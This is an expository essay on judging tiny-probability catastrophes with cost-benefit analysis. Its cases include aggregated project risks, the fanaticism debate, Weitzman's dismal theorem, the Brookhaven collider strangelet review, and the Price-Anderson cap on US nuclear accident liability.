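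"Probing the Improbable" applied the method to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. The paper set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths, which meant that, with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. (At $10 million a life, 1,000 deaths cost $10 billion, nearly the same as in the base example.) Even if only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of that quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 percent. The paper found no good argument for a figure that low and concluded that the current safety report should not be the last word. This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because the paper also gave no argument that the true figure was above 0.15 percent. The example does show that physicists alone could not settle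 whether to go ahead, since somebody also had to choose the acceptable number of expected deaths.

Some tiny probabilities can be estimated reliably. Ord and colleagues cite the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if we couldn't predict probabilities below one in a million. A lottery operator knows how many tickets there are and how the draw works, and can check the predictions against thousands of past draws. The makers of a new and dangerous product usually have no such record.

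### A thousand projects a year

Even if p really is one in a million, the combined risk can be much larger if other firms have similar projects. Suppose 1,000 such projects go ahead every year for a century, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 projects causes it is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 9.5 percent.

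Every person on Earth would then face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person would need $10,000 a year to accept that risk. The projects together would earn $10 trillion a year, or $1,250 a person. The ratio of risk to gain is the same for a single project, where each person bears a risk valued at $10 for $1.25 of gain, but $10 is small enough to dismiss easily.

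A regulator could approve every project whose chance of causing a catastrophe is no higher than society's break-even of 1 in 8 million. If all 100,000 projects carried that risk, the chance of a catastrophe within the century would be about 1.2 percent. The projects' gains would just cover the expected loss, but the public might well object to a 1.2 percent chance of extinction no matter how much money the firms made.

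The same formula can convert the risk over a long period into the risk over a shorter one. Shulman and Thornley combine Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to get at least a 17 percent chance over the next century of a disaster that kills 5 billion people or more. If the risk is the same in every decade, a 17 percent chance over the century means about 1.85 percent per decade. Ord's estimates are largely judgement, and Shulman and Thornley call the ones for AI the most speculative.

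Experience does little to show which projects are safe. A record of 1,000 projects with no catastrophe is 99.9 percent likely if p is one in a million and 99 percent likely if p is one in 100,000, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart. Yet society loses more than ten times as much per project at the higher probability.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers think we should not multiply very small probabilities by very large stakes. The idea goes back to the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Someone who maximised expected value would pay any price to play, even though three-quarters of players win $4 or less.

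In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people who maximize expected utility will needlessly and very probably end up poor. He would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. According to Wikipedia, Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 as a solution to the St. Petersburg game. It would also give you a reason to refuse a stranger who promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow in return for your wallet today.

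Philosophers call the opposite view fanaticism. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defines a fanatic as someone who thinks that for any sure gain, there is a larger gain that would be better to pursue even if the chance of getting it is tiny. Barrett thinks a decision theory should avoid fanaticism.

One in a million may not be small enough to ignore. The essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* discusses Monton's proposal using an example probability of about 1 in 10²⁰. At those odds, even a trillion projects would together carry a risk of only 1 in 100 million, so ignoring that risk is harmless unless the stakes are far beyond 8 billion lives. A thousand projects with a one-in-a-million risk each would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000. When L includes only people now alive, maximizing expected value isn't fanatical about the firm's product, because society accepts the $10 billion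 gain at any risk below 1 in 8 million. The more future people we count, the lower that break-even risk becomes, so Monton's objection is strongest against the largest values of L.

People act on risks of around one in a million in everyday life. For example, wearing a seatbelt is sensible even though the chance that it will save someone's life on a given short trip is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts this example but treats a seatbelt as a way to reduce a person's overall risk across many trips. On that view, the example doesn't show that people should make large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance. The distinction seems right for an isolated gamble, but the risks add up when thousands of firms each take a gamble of the same kind.

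Discounting also depends on how we divide up the risks. Suppose a government ignores any risk below one in a million, and a firm has a project with a risk of 1 in 100,000. The firm can divide the project into 20 smaller ones, each with a risk of 1 in 2 million, and the government will ignore all 20. The same problem can arise with an undivided project. If it could kill everyone in 20 different ways, each with a chance of 1 in 2 million, someone who considers them separately will ignore them all.

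One fix is to apply the threshold to the combined risk of all projects, but somebody then has to decide which projects to combine and over what period. If the government combines enough projects, almost any risk will count, and the rule will no longer exclude much.

Philosophers have tried more careful rules, such as tail discounting, which ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed small share of probability at each end. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind leads either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the ignored share vary with the situation doesn't help, in his view, because the same two problems return.

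A sharp threshold also gives strange results for probabilities close to it. If the threshold is one in a million, a 0.99-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is ignored, while a 1.01-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people counts in full. A government following the rule would choose the first. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this is part of a more general problem. They describe a series of risks, each slightly less likely than the one before but vastly more harmful. If each risk is worse than the one before, then a minute chance of an enormous harm is eventually worse than a large chance of a moderate one, which they call recklessness. If some risk is not worse than the one before, then a trivial reduction in probability can outweigh any increase in harm, which they call timidity. We can avoid both only by giving up the principle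 that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who gives a possibility a probability of zero will not take any bet on it, however good the odds. A regulator who considered the firm's catastrophe impossible would therefore refuse to spend even $1 on a device that prevented it, although the device would save 8,000 lives in expectation.

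These replies make it hard to defend a cutoff anywhere near one in a million, because risks of that size from separate projects can easily add up to a serious one. They don't prove that we should follow expected value for probabilities of 1 in 10²⁰ or smaller.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Another way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating a decision is to limit how bad an outcome can be. The essay *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists this approach, called bounded utility, among the alternatives. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how much can depend on where the limit is set.

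In Weitzman's model, people don't know how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and have to learn this from a limited number of observations. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, uncertainty about its width gives people's predictions "fat tails", meaning that probability falls much more slowly as outcomes get more extreme than it would if the width were known. An extra dollar also matters more the poorer people are, and for bad enough outcomes its value rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of having a little more to consume in the future is therefore infinite, and it stays infinite after any finite number of observations.

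To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumes that consumption cannot fall below a floor. He sets the floor using a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation or even all life on Earth. The floor is about 1 percent of current consumption if that figure is 100 times annual consumption per head, and about 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times. His dismal theorem is that the expected value grows without limit as this figure rises. A cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe could therefore depend mostly on a number that nobody knows how to estimate.

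Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. One is that the harm from losing a little more consumption becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. The world should then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks no real society would pay that. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he also complains that the same reasoning would apply to engineered germs, nuclear proliferation, enslavement by robots and many other dangers. If the expected loss from each were infinite, a government would have no way to decide which to deal with first.

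The theorem also holds only if the tail is fat enough. Nordhaus looked at falls in output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, many caused by wars or swings in commodity prices. Very large falls were rare enough that the expected value would be finite unless people disliked risk much more than economists usually find. This is useful evidence about national disasters, but most of those countries could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, which they could not do if every country collapsed at once.

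Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the critique. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he agrees that real societies would not pay an infinite amount, and that the infinity is easy to remove by cutting off the tail or limiting the harm. He objects that the finite answer still depends heavily on how one does this. The firm's product illustrates both points. With L at $80 quadrillion, the expected loss is finite at any probability, so Nordhaus is right that the calculation is possible. But adding 1,000 years of future people moves society's break-even probability from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 100 million, and adding a million years would move it to about 1 in 100 billion. Weitzman thought this problem was unusual because, he wrote, the possible damage in the overwhelming majority of cost-benefit analyses is limited to a part of what society has.

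## The Brookhaven particle collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory, a research centre on Long Island funded by the US government, was preparing to start a new particle collider. The laboratory stood to gain knowledge and scientific standing rather than money. The case is useful alongside the commercial ones because someone published a full cost-benefit calculation for it, including a monetary value for the end of the world.

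The calculation has values for B, L and p but none for G or W, so it can only show whether society loses on balance. Still, the laboratory's position was somewhat like the firm's, because its physicists would get the credit for any discoveries while taxpayers paid for the machine and everyone on Earth shared the risk.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, collides gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. In July 1999 Scientific American printed a letter from a reader who wondered whether it might create a small black hole that would swallow the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but added that the collisions might produce a new form of matter called strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible" (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016), but newspapers reported the story. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists,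 including Wilczek, to review the danger.

### The strangelet reaction

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so packing many of them together forces some into high-energy states. Adding a third kind can lower the total energy. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract a nearby nucleus, which has a positive charge, and absorb it. It could then capture electrons until its charge was negative again and absorb another nucleus. In the worst case this would continue until the whole Earth had become a ball roughly a hundred metres across.

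*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), the report of Marburger's committee, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small pieces of it, called strangelets, would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to make one, and it would have to be negatively charged. A positive strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in the material around it, like an unusually heavy atom. The committee thought each condition unlikely. Strangelets are cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A model that deliberately overstates the chance gives one dangerous strangelet in 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the probability of making a dangerous strangelet in that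 time would be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

Physicists had also looked for strangelets in earlier experiments. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) describes two searches that found none, one at Brookhaven led by committee member Jack Sandweiss and another at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. These searches covered too few collisions to rule out a disaster at RHIC, so Busza and colleagues did not base their argument on them.

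### Posner's calculation

In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner worked out whether the collider was worth its risk. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, gives his figures. Posner assumed that RHIC would bring benefits of $250 million a year for ten years. Discounted at 3 percent a year, these come to about $2.1 billion. The collider cost $1.7 billion, which leaves a net benefit B of about $400 million.

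Posner calculated L by taking 6 billion deaths, doubling that to include future people who would never live, and valuing each life at $50,000, which gives $600 trillion. He set p at 1 in 10 million a year, so the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's life after discounting. Subtracting this from the net benefit gives −$100 million, so the collider fails the cost-benefit test.

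Parson then uses an estimate from physicists at CERN, who had argued that the risk was no higher than 1 in 500 million a year. At that probability, the discounted expected loss is about $10 million, and the collider has a net benefit of $390 million.

The break-even probability lies between these two. At 3 percent, a loss of $1 a year for ten years is worth about $8.53 today, so society breaks even when p × $600 trillion × 8.53 equals $400 million, or when p is about 1 in 13 million a year. Posner's figure is only slightly higher, and he chose it as a value between two groups' upper limits. The result also depends on the time period. In *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, Hemel reads Posner's 1 in 10 million as the risk for the whole decade. The expected loss is then about $50 million, and the collider passes the cost-benefit test.

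The benefits are just as uncertain. Parson points out that if they were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider would barely cover its costs even with no risk. Posner says later in the book that the true benefit might be close to zero or negative, while Parson thinks some people would put it at $1 billion a year, which would raise the break-even probability to about 1 in 750,000 a year.

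Brookhaven was already preparing to switch the collider on when the committee reported, and cancelling it could not have recovered money already spent. If the laboratory had spent the collider's entire $1.7 billion cost by then, B for the remaining decision would have been the full $2.1 billion, and the collider would have passed at Posner's own probability. The break-even probability would have been about 1 in 2.4 million a year.

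### A lower value of life for smaller risks

The $50,000 is far below the usual value of a statistical life. Posner accepts values of a few million dollars for ordinary risks, but he divides them by about a hundred when the probability of death is below one in a million. Parson estimates that a conventional value would make L between 40 and 100 times larger. The break-even probability would then fall to between 1 in 500 million and 1 in 1.3 billion a year. At CERN's figure of 1 in 500 million, the expected loss would be between $400 million and $1 billion, so the collider would at best break even.

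Posner gives three reasons for the cut, and Parson finds none of them persuasive. First, Posner says that studies of how people trade money for safety don't cover such small risks. Parson replies that studies could hardly cover them, because at $5 million a life the sums would be a few dollars or less, and that a lack of studies is not evidence for a lower value. Second, Posner says that people tend to ignore tiny risks. But they often exaggerate risks that are unfamiliar, frightening or outside their control, and a strangelet disaster is all of these. Third, Posner argues by analogy that since the amount people want per unit of risk changes with the size of the risk when risks are large, it may also change when they are very small. Parson answers that the standard models that produce this effect at high risks also imply a constant value of life for all risks below about 1 in 1,000.

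The cut also produces odd rankings, in which the death of a quarter of humanity can count as five times as bad as the death of everyone. Posner puts the cost of an asteroid strike that kills all 6 billion people at $600 trillion. A smaller strike that kills 1.5 billion has a probability above one in a million, so he uses $2 million a life and gets $3 quadrillion.

According to Hemel, the philosopher Peter Singer called Posner's reasoning about small risks "bizarre", but Hemel finds it rather intuitive. He notes that people would want an enormous sum to play Russian roulette, yet at some point they stop paying for slightly better seat belts. The seat belt example does not support a lower value per unit of risk when the risk is small. Someone with a constant value of life would also stop paying at some point, because a very small improvement in safety is worth very little money.

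In Posner's defence, he makes the cut to keep his estimate of the loss low. Since the collider fails the cost-benefit test at his probability even with the cut, a higher value of life only strengthens his conclusion. The cut matters much more for someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 500 million, because at that risk the collider passes easily only with the cut.

### Parson's doubts about the method

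Posner also has a quick test for whether a government is spending enough to avoid a danger. He divides the yearly spending by L to get the probability that the spending implies. If the real probability is much higher, the government should spend more. Parson supposes that safety reviews and delays at RHIC cost $1 million a year. Dividing that by an L of $600 trillion gives an implied probability of 1 in 600 million.

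The test compares total spending with the total expected loss, but a government needs to know how much another dollar would reduce the risk. Suppose that spending E on precautions brings the yearly probability down to P = kE⁻ᵃ, so that 1 percent more spending cuts the probability by about *a* percent. Spending plus expected loss, E + PL, is smallest when E = *a*PL, so Posner's ratio E/L should equal P only if *a* is 1. If precautions do nothing, *a* is zero and the right amount to spend on them is zero, however terrible the disaster. For RHIC, Parson sees no obvious way to limit the risk except to close the collider or restrict that kind of research.

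He concludes that calculations will not settle a decision this large. He expects people to decide on other grounds and then produce numbers to justify their choice. He sees the decision as a choice between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, and doubts that adding up what individuals would pay can represent it. He does credit the calculations with making physicists and governments state what the research is worth and who bears its risks.

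Parson is right that the inputs are too uncertain to give a reliable answer of plus or minus $100 million. But the break-even probability is more useful than the final total because it gives a safety review a target. A review that could confidently put p far below 1 in a billion a year would decide the question for most of the values of B and L above.

### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

Both groups of physicists used natural collisions to calculate risk bounds, which are upper limits on the probability p, rather than measuring p itself. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei such as iron. Busza and colleagues estimate that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon's surface over 5 billion years, compared with RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. The Moon is still there, so such collisions can produce a dangerous strangelet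 only very rarely, if ever.

However, a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so the products fly off at high speed and may break apart before they stop. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy and might leave a strangelet almost at rest. To allow for this difference, the committee counts only one in a million of the Moon's iron collisions, which leaves 10²². Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion, for the whole ten-year run.

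Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, instead considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Such a collision could also leave behind a slow strangelet, which would drift into the gas that forms a new star and could later convert the star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so this cannot happen often. The resulting upper bound on the risk from the collider is 1 in 500 million a year, or 1 in 50 million over ten years. If strangelets consume stars very slowly, the explosions are harder to see, and the bound is a hundred times weaker.

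The table applies Posner's L of $600 trillion to each bound, as though the true probability were that high.

| Evidence | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound | Posner's expected loss at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron collisions at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 | $10,000 |
| Supernovae | 1 in 50 million | 120 | $10 million |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 | $1 billion |
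| Moon, iron collisions at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 | $5 billion |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energy | No useful bound | – | – |

The net benefit of $400 million exceeds the losses in the first two rows but not those in the next two. Busza and colleagues take the first row most seriously because they think that lower energies are more likely to produce strangelets and that iron is a reasonable substitute for gold. The weaker bounds come from requiring conditions closer to those at RHIC.

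These are the figures from the final version of the committee's paper, and other versions differ. The first version had bounds about ten times weaker, including one of 1 in 5,000, which the committee described as part of "a comfortable margin of error". (Parson lists the bounds of 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 50,000 as yearly risks, but the committee calculated them for the whole ten years.)

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent warned that the bounds could also fail if strangelets had certain properties. For example, a strangelet might survive long enough to stop inside the collider's shielding and begin to grow, but decay long before it could end up in a star. Supernovae would then provide no evidence about the danger. The committee accepted this in its final paper and said that observation alone gives no fully satisfactory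 limit. Kent's warning does not affect the theoretical case for safety.

### Whether 120 expected deaths is a small number

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002), Kent asks whether the bounds would be reassuring without that theoretical case. He multiplies the supernova bound of 2 in 100 million by 6 billion people and gets 120 expected deaths. He argues that no government would have let the collider run if Brookhaven had known it would kill exactly 120 members of the public. People usually dislike large gambles, so a small chance of killing everyone should seem at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. At the usual value of $10 million per life, 120 deaths cost $1.2 billion, three times the collider's net benefit, which supports his argument.

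Some of the original reassurances were plainly wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a bound of 1 in 500 million a year allows a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues removed their reassuring descriptions of the bounds and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments based on the first version of their paper, and as far as he knew, nobody asked the government to reconsider.

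Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He would be right if anyone treated the result as a forecast. If a machine runs 1,000 times without failing, a failure rate above about 1 in 300 is unlikely, but the rate may be zero, and nobody should predict three failures in the next 1,000 runs. Kent likewise writes that all the evidence about RHIC is consistent with a risk of zero, and that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

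An upper bound on a risk can be far from an estimate of it, as Dar and colleagues' figures for ALICE show. This experiment, then planned for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, would run at about 30 times RHIC's energy. Nature produces far fewer head-on collisions at that energy, so the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 53,000. Applying that factor to their main bound for RHIC gives a bound for ALICE of roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. The bound is weaker because there is less evidence, and that is no reason to think ALICE is more dangerous. Dar and colleagues recommended finding better arguments before ALICE ran.

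But De Rújula's reply doesn't answer Kent's main point. Both groups had presented the bounds as sufficient on their own, which is true only if we would go ahead even at the highest probability the bound allows. Kent thinks we would not in the case of the supernova bound. The case for running RHIC therefore has to rest largely on theory.

That case is strong because several independent arguments would all have to be wrong before RHIC could make a dangerous strangelet. Physicists at Harvard told Hemel that the risk was effectively zero, and one said it was too close to zero for cost-benefit analysis to be useful. Posner's break-even risk over ten years is about 1 in 1.3 million. The collider would fail his test if there were roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. Nobody can rule out such figures by calculation, for the reasons Ord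 and colleagues gave, but the second looks too high because disaster would require four separate conditions and the Moon has survived. Kent notes, however, that the bounds based on the Moon rest on some of the same assumptions as the theory, so they are not entirely independent of it.

### How strict a limit should be

Kent also derives a limit on acceptable risk from existing policy. Under British guidelines for storing radioactive waste, operators were to keep improving safety until the yearly risk fell below one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. A one-in-a-million chance of killing five people is 0.000005 expected deaths a year. To keep expected deaths that low with 6 billion lives at stake, the yearly probability of catastrophe would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵. Kent estimates that 10¹⁷ people could live in the next billion years, and counting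 them lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ seems far too strict as a general rule. At $10 million a life, 0.000005 expected deaths a year amount to a loss of $50 a year, and few people would give up a project worth $400 million to avoid that. The waste guidelines may be sensible where extra safety costs little, but they don't show how much society should give up when the only precaution is to cancel the project. Kent concedes that his comparison leaves out benefits, and that counting them might justify a looser limit. He replies that the physicists had claimed the risk was negligible, not that the benefits outweighed it.

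Some people at Brookhaven and CERN suggested that an artificial risk might be acceptable if it were smaller than the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which is perhaps 1 in a billion a year. The supernova bound of 1 in 500 million a year is about twice this limit. Kent objects that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes.

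*Extinction Risks and Particle Physics*, a 2008 Practical Ethics post about the Large Hadron Collider, starts from the benefits instead. If an experiment has a probability p of ending humanity and otherwise makes every life better by a factor X, it is worth doing in expectation when X is greater than 1/(1 − p). For a one-in-a-billion risk, the required improvement is about one part in a billion. The post argues that physics has probably achieved this much, counting spin-offs such as the World Wide Web, which began at CERN. Including future people doesn't change the answer if they gain in the same proportion, because their number multiplies both the expected gain and the expected loss. If the gains fade after a few generations, the improvement for people alive today must be much larger.

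Readers of the post suggested a better alternative to cancelling, which was to delay the collider and study the risk further. Little of the benefit would be lost, because the discoveries would still come, only later. In Posner's calculation, putting off $400 million of net benefit for a year at a 3 percent discount rate costs about $12 million, plus the expense of keeping the machine idle. Someone who accepted Posner's estimate of a $500 million expected loss would gain from a year's research that removed even a tenth of it. The delay would waste the $12 million in the eyes of anyone who already thought the risk was zero. Kent thought more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious early experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a great deal.

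### Three in a million

Scientists had faced a similar choice in the 1940s. Before the first atomic bomb test, some at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air or the oceans. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had told her he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. He said calculations had put it slightly lower.

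Kent could not see where such a number came from. The Los Alamos analysis gave strong physical reasons why the reaction could not sustain itself, but no probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had helped with the original theoretical work. Kent learned through another physicist that Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

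Bethe's dismissal applies to the estimate, not to whether Compton would have accepted that level of risk. Kent infers that he probably would have, since he apparently never corrected Buck's account. With a little over 2 billion people alive at the time, a probability of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing millions of people a year, so the bomb could have saved more lives than that, but only if it shortened the war. Kent found no sign that Buck's readers objected.

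## Nuclear power and the cap on accident liability

Unlike Brookhaven's collider, a commercial nuclear reactor has an owner with profits at stake. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has capped US reactor owners' liability for accidents. Congress therefore created part of the gap between W and L, and that part would exist even if the firm were rich. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports 94 licensed US reactors, which generate about a fifth of the country's electricity.

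### Why the industry wanted a cap

In the 1950s, fear of enormous damages claims deterred private companies from investing in nuclear power. Insurers could not remove this threat because one accident might cost more than they could pay, they had no accident record to base predictions on, and there were very few reactors to spread the risk across. By pooling their money, they could offer $60 million of cover per accident. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

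The Act was meant to guarantee money for victims and to remove the threat that kept private firms away, according to a draft report to Congress that the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, approved in *SECY-21-0072* (Hanson 2021). In 1975 Congress began to replace the public money with payments from reactor owners. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, enough for the industry's own coverage to exceed $560 million, and the federal promise to pay effectively ended for reactors of that size.

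### How the cover works

The cover now has two layers. The first is $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. The owners of all large reactors fund the second layer, but only after an accident causes more than $500 million in damages. They share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent.

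The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds this up for 95 reactors. With the surcharge, each reactor's owner pays up to $165.9 million, and the total cap is about $16.3 billion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives figures that come to about $16.1 billion, because it counts only 94 reactors. (The other one, at San Onofre in California, has closed but still belongs to the insurance pool.)

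Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims could wait almost seven years for the whole second layer. If the damages exceed the cap, Congress has to decide whether to provide more, but the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. No US accident has needed money from the second layer. The most expensive, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost the insurers about $71 million.

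In return for the cap, reactor owners accept something close to strict liability. They take on all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, and after a severe release they give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. People can't insure their own property against a nuclear accident, because ordinary US property policies exclude it.

The NRC recommended in 2021 that Congress extend the Act for only 10 years instead of the usual 20, mainly because companies were about to deploy new kinds of reactor (Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021)). In 2024 Congress extended it for 40 years, to the end of 2065.

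Some new reactors are small enough to fall under much weaker rules. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't contribute to the second layer, and their liability stops at $560 million, the figure from 1957. The owner's insurance pays first, and the federal government pays the rest up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a NuScale plant where one policy of at most $74 million would cover six reactors. A small reactor contains less radioactive material, so L may be lower too, but the $560 million limit isn't based on an estimate of L for these designs.

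### The cost above the cap

For one reactor running for one year, the expected harm that the industry doesn't pay for is p × (L − cap), where p is the chance of an accident that year and L is the damage it would do. If an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the cap is $16.3 billion, this unpaid harm is $484,000 a year when p is 1 in a million and $48.4 million a year when p is 1 in 10,000.

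This formula treats the whole industry as one firm. An owner with a single reactor bears much less of the cost of its own accident. It would lose the reactor and owe $165.9 million, while other owners would contribute up to $15.6 billion. In exchange, it has to contribute when other owners have accidents. If all reactors are equally risky, what it pays for others' accidents equals, on average, what others pay for its own. But an owner who makes one reactor safer still gets only a small part of the benefit.

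A reactor's revenue is large compared with most of these figures. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office calculated in *Results and Implications of the Analysis* that an extra $6 million a year would raise the cost of electricity from a new reactor by 1 percent, which implies that the reactor needs about $600 million a year to cover the cost of building and running it. The missing cost is less than 0.1 percent of that if the chance of an accident is 1 in a million, and 8 percent if it is 1 in 10,000. An older reactor of average size that sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour would earn only about $320 million a year, so the missing cost at 1 in 10,000 would equal 15 percent of its revenue.

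Society can still gain from a reactor whose owner doesn't pay its full cost. Suppose an average US reactor closes and existing gas plants replace its electricity. At the Congressional Budget Office's emission rates, the gas plants would release about 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The office expected new reactors to become the cheapest option at a carbon charge of $45 a tonne. If avoiding a tonne is worth that much, the reactor's benefit is $165 million a year, more than three times the missing cost when p is 1 in 10,000. If the two kinds of electricity otherwise cost the same, society breaks even when p is about 1 in 3,000.

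The case for new reactors is weaker because they are so expensive to build. The Budget Office estimated their total cost at about 30 percent above that of gas plants. For a reactor that needs $600 million a year, the difference is roughly $140 million a year. This difference matters far more than the accident risk unless the accident probability p is in the thousandths or ten-thousandths.

Some reactors may even have been worth running for society but not for their owners. Thirteen US reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, and the Congressional Research Service reports that seven of them could not compete in their regional electricity markets. Those markets paid the owners nothing for avoiding emissions. Congress has since created a tax credit of up to 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which could be worth about $120 million a year to an average reactor.

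Further subsidizing clean electricity is a poor justification for the liability cap. The Congressional Budget Office considers such subsidies less efficient than a charge on carbon dioxide. They make electricity cheaper than its true cost, so people use too much of it, and taxpayers pay the difference.

### What Fukushima cost

The $500 billion accident is much larger than the official estimates for Fukushima. In March 2011 an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The nuclear reaction shut down as designed, but the fuel kept producing heat from radioactive decay, and the tsunami knocked out power to the cooling systems. Three reactors released radioactive material, and people had to leave areas up to 30 miles away.

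The draft report that Hanson approved puts the damage at more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars. In *Nuclear industry critics take aim at liability cap extension*, a critic named Lyman cites a similar figure from Japan, about $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service puts it at more than $90 billion, but that figure comes from media reports and covers only damage to the public. By comparison, cleaning up Three Mile Island cost $973 million. Two accidents that both damaged a reactor core can therefore differ in cost by a factor of 200.

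If an accident would cause $200 billion in losses and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss above the cap falls from $48.4 million a year to $18.4 million. The cap would be higher in an accident like Fukushima, because releases from three reactors would trigger three sets of payments. The Congressional Research Service puts the limit at $47.8 billion in that case, which would leave Congress or the victims to pay about $152 billion of a $200 billion loss.

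### Estimating the probability

Engineers estimate the chance of a severe accident with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire or an earthquake, and work out which safety systems would have to fail for the core to be damaged. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators all fail in 1 of every 1,000 outages, and the staff then fail to restore power soon enough in 1 case out of 10. This sequence would damage the core on average once in 200,000 years. The engineers add up the frequencies of the sequences they have found, then estimate how often a damaged core would release radioactive material outside the plant and how much harm that would do.

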